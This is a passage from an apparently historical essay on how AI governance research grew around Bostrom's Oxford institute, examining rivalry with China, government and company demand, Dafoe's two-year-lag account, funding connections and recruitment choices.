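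Rivalry does explain what researchers did next. In a 2018 report, Jeffrey Ding compared China's plan with its earlier technology policies and devised an index of countries' AI potential. The report would hardly have taken that form without the plan. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh needed public talk of a race before they could warn against it, and the Georgetown centre found officials in Washington who were already worried about China. Rivalry gave researchers good reason to pay more attention to states than to companies, without requiring them to change their politics.

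### Demand from governments and companies

Governments were asking for advice well before September 2017. In 2016 the Future of Humanity Institute received visitors from the Singaporean prime minister's office, the French parliament and Japan's trade ministry. It also consulted with the British prime minister's office and the US Department of Defense. An institute with such visitors will want to hire people who can answer policy questions.

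But insiders had helped create the demand. According to the Future of Life Institute's *FLI 2016 Annual Report* (2017), the White House's AI reports cited the open letters on AI and autonomous weapons that the institute had organised in 2015. The Oxford and Cambridge researchers had offered to design policies for governments before many governments had asked for any.

Some of the demand for governance research came from company leaders. In his 2017 Boston talk, Dafoe said that Altman and Hassabis were asking what voting rule should control a superintelligence once they had built it. This is a question about concentrated power, asked by two of the people most likely to hold it. Such demand helps explain why the Oxford group wrote for decision makers, which neither AlphaGo nor new money can explain. It doesn't explain criticism that the companies didn't want to hear.

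### Dafoe's two-year lag

Dafoe's explanation combines several of these causes. He told Wiblin and Harris that interest in AI governance grew for the same reasons as interest in AI safety, including *Superintelligence* and AlphaGo, but about two years later. He thought AI researchers probably saw the problem first because social scientists and policymakers were further from the technology.

He was repeating what several people had said at the Asilomar conference in January 2017, that AI strategy was where AI safety had been at the Puerto Rico conference two years earlier. According to the story, a doctoral student and their supervisor ran into each other there, and neither had known the other was interested in AI safety.

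Misalignment and races are also logically connected. In Boston, Dafoe described the conjecture that developers may find it fairly easy to check whether a finished AI system has the right goals if they have enough time to test it, and almost impossible if they don't. Whether they have enough time depends on their competitors, so someone who starts out concerned about misalignment can become concerned about races without any change in politics.

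Governance research lagged behind technical safety research more in people than in ideas or money. Bostrom had discussed both technical safety and strategy in his 2014 book, and the 2015 grants competition invited proposals on both, but the new governance researchers began to join only in 2016. One possible reason is distance from the technology. AI Impacts suggests another, that the route into non-technical work was harder to define. Dafoe said that almost all the political scientists he had spoken to thought the subject important, but that some branches of the discipline prefer statistics and experiments, which are hard to apply to the future.

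His account also led him to predict that the research community would be much larger in two years. The Georgetown centre opened in 2019, so he was right, though he was working hard to make it happen.

The lag explains why technical safety grew first and why lawyers, physicists and political scientists then took up governance at about the same time. It doesn't fit AI Now, whose founders were not responding to fears of superintelligence. It also doesn't explain why the Oxford group paid less attention to employers than to governments, since social scientists study both.

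### How insiders chose the newcomers

Personal and professional connections influenced who entered the field. Open Philanthropy disclosed many of them in *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015). Five applicants in the 2015 competition were current or former employees or associates of Bostrom's institute. Amodei helped review the first round. Daniel Dewey, who helped run the competition, worked at the institute. He was a friend of Nick Beckstead, an Open Philanthropy analyst who took part in the funder's decisions and had also worked at the institute. MIRI was an applicant, and its director shared a house with two other Open Philanthropy analysts, including Helen Toner.

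The competition may still have been fair. A panel of reviewers chose the winners, and Open Philanthropy thought it had not unduly favoured either mainstream academics or people already in the field. But similar connections affected later grants. Open Philanthropy names Beckstead as the investigator of its 2018 grant for Dafoe's work at Oxford.

Dafoe sent newcomers in the same direction. He told Wiblin and Harris that people should read *Superintelligence* and Yudkowsky, watch talks from effective altruism conferences, and perhaps email Carrick Flynn or apply to Bostrom's institute. He wanted intelligent, driven people, and thought that those without the most useful training could retrain within a year. This advice favours people who find the founders' arguments persuasive, or at least worth a year of study, though it does not exclude socialists.

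New researchers can therefore spread the founders' influence instead of diluting it. Dafoe, Garfinkel and Ding, who account for all the governance work among the new first authors, did that work at or with Bostrom's institute. If we credit insiders with the work of people they recruited, none of the three counts as an independent entrant. This is partly because the names came from the institute's publication list, which leaves out anyone who pursued the same questions elsewhere.

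Some money did reach other institutions. In May 2017 Open Philanthropy gave the law school at the University of California, Los Angeles, about $1.5 million for a fellowship, research and meetings, according to *UCLA School of Law — AI Governance*. That was five times its grant for Dafoe's research at Yale two months later. Toner investigated the grant, so an insider's colleagues still chose the recipient, but they could not easily control what legal scholars would conclude.

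### What politics could still explain

None of the rival causes fully explains why governments seemed a more urgent threat than companies. The 2015 applicants had named only governments as bad actors, and a year later Bostrom's institute was looking for a specialist in international relations. That choice made the group likely to concentrate on states. A director worried about employers might have advertised for a labour economist, or one worried about Google for a competition lawyer. Politics could have affected the research through that choice without anyone forbidding a topic.

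A forecast that governments would take over AI development could have produced the same advertisement. Dafoe's career also suggests that chance played a part. He told Wiblin and Harris that he had originally meant to study AI's effects on labour but became "distracted" by war and peace between great powers. He later encouraged newcomers to work on unemployment, inequality and the welfare state if that suited them better.

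Politics is a more plausible explanation for the difference in remedies. Jade Leung said in 2018 that the Oxford group did not yet have robust policy recommendations for the near term because so much was uncertain. AI Now made 20 recommendations in 2017 and 2018. The Oxford group was studying a technology that did not exist, so some of its caution was justified. But while researchers wait for better evidence, companies keep operating under the existing rules, and people who are comfortable with those rules will find it easier to wait.

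The first recruits included nobody known for work on trade unions or competition law, and this absence is the hardest part to judge because we don't know how many such people applied. GovAI was receiving "a lot of applications" from around the world in 2018. If its early application files survive, someone could compare the people it turned down with those it hired. A pattern of rejecting qualified applicants who were critical of corporate power would be much better evidence for the critics' case than anything now public. If hardly any such people applied, the explanation would have to start with who heard about the jobs and who wanted to work for Bostrom.
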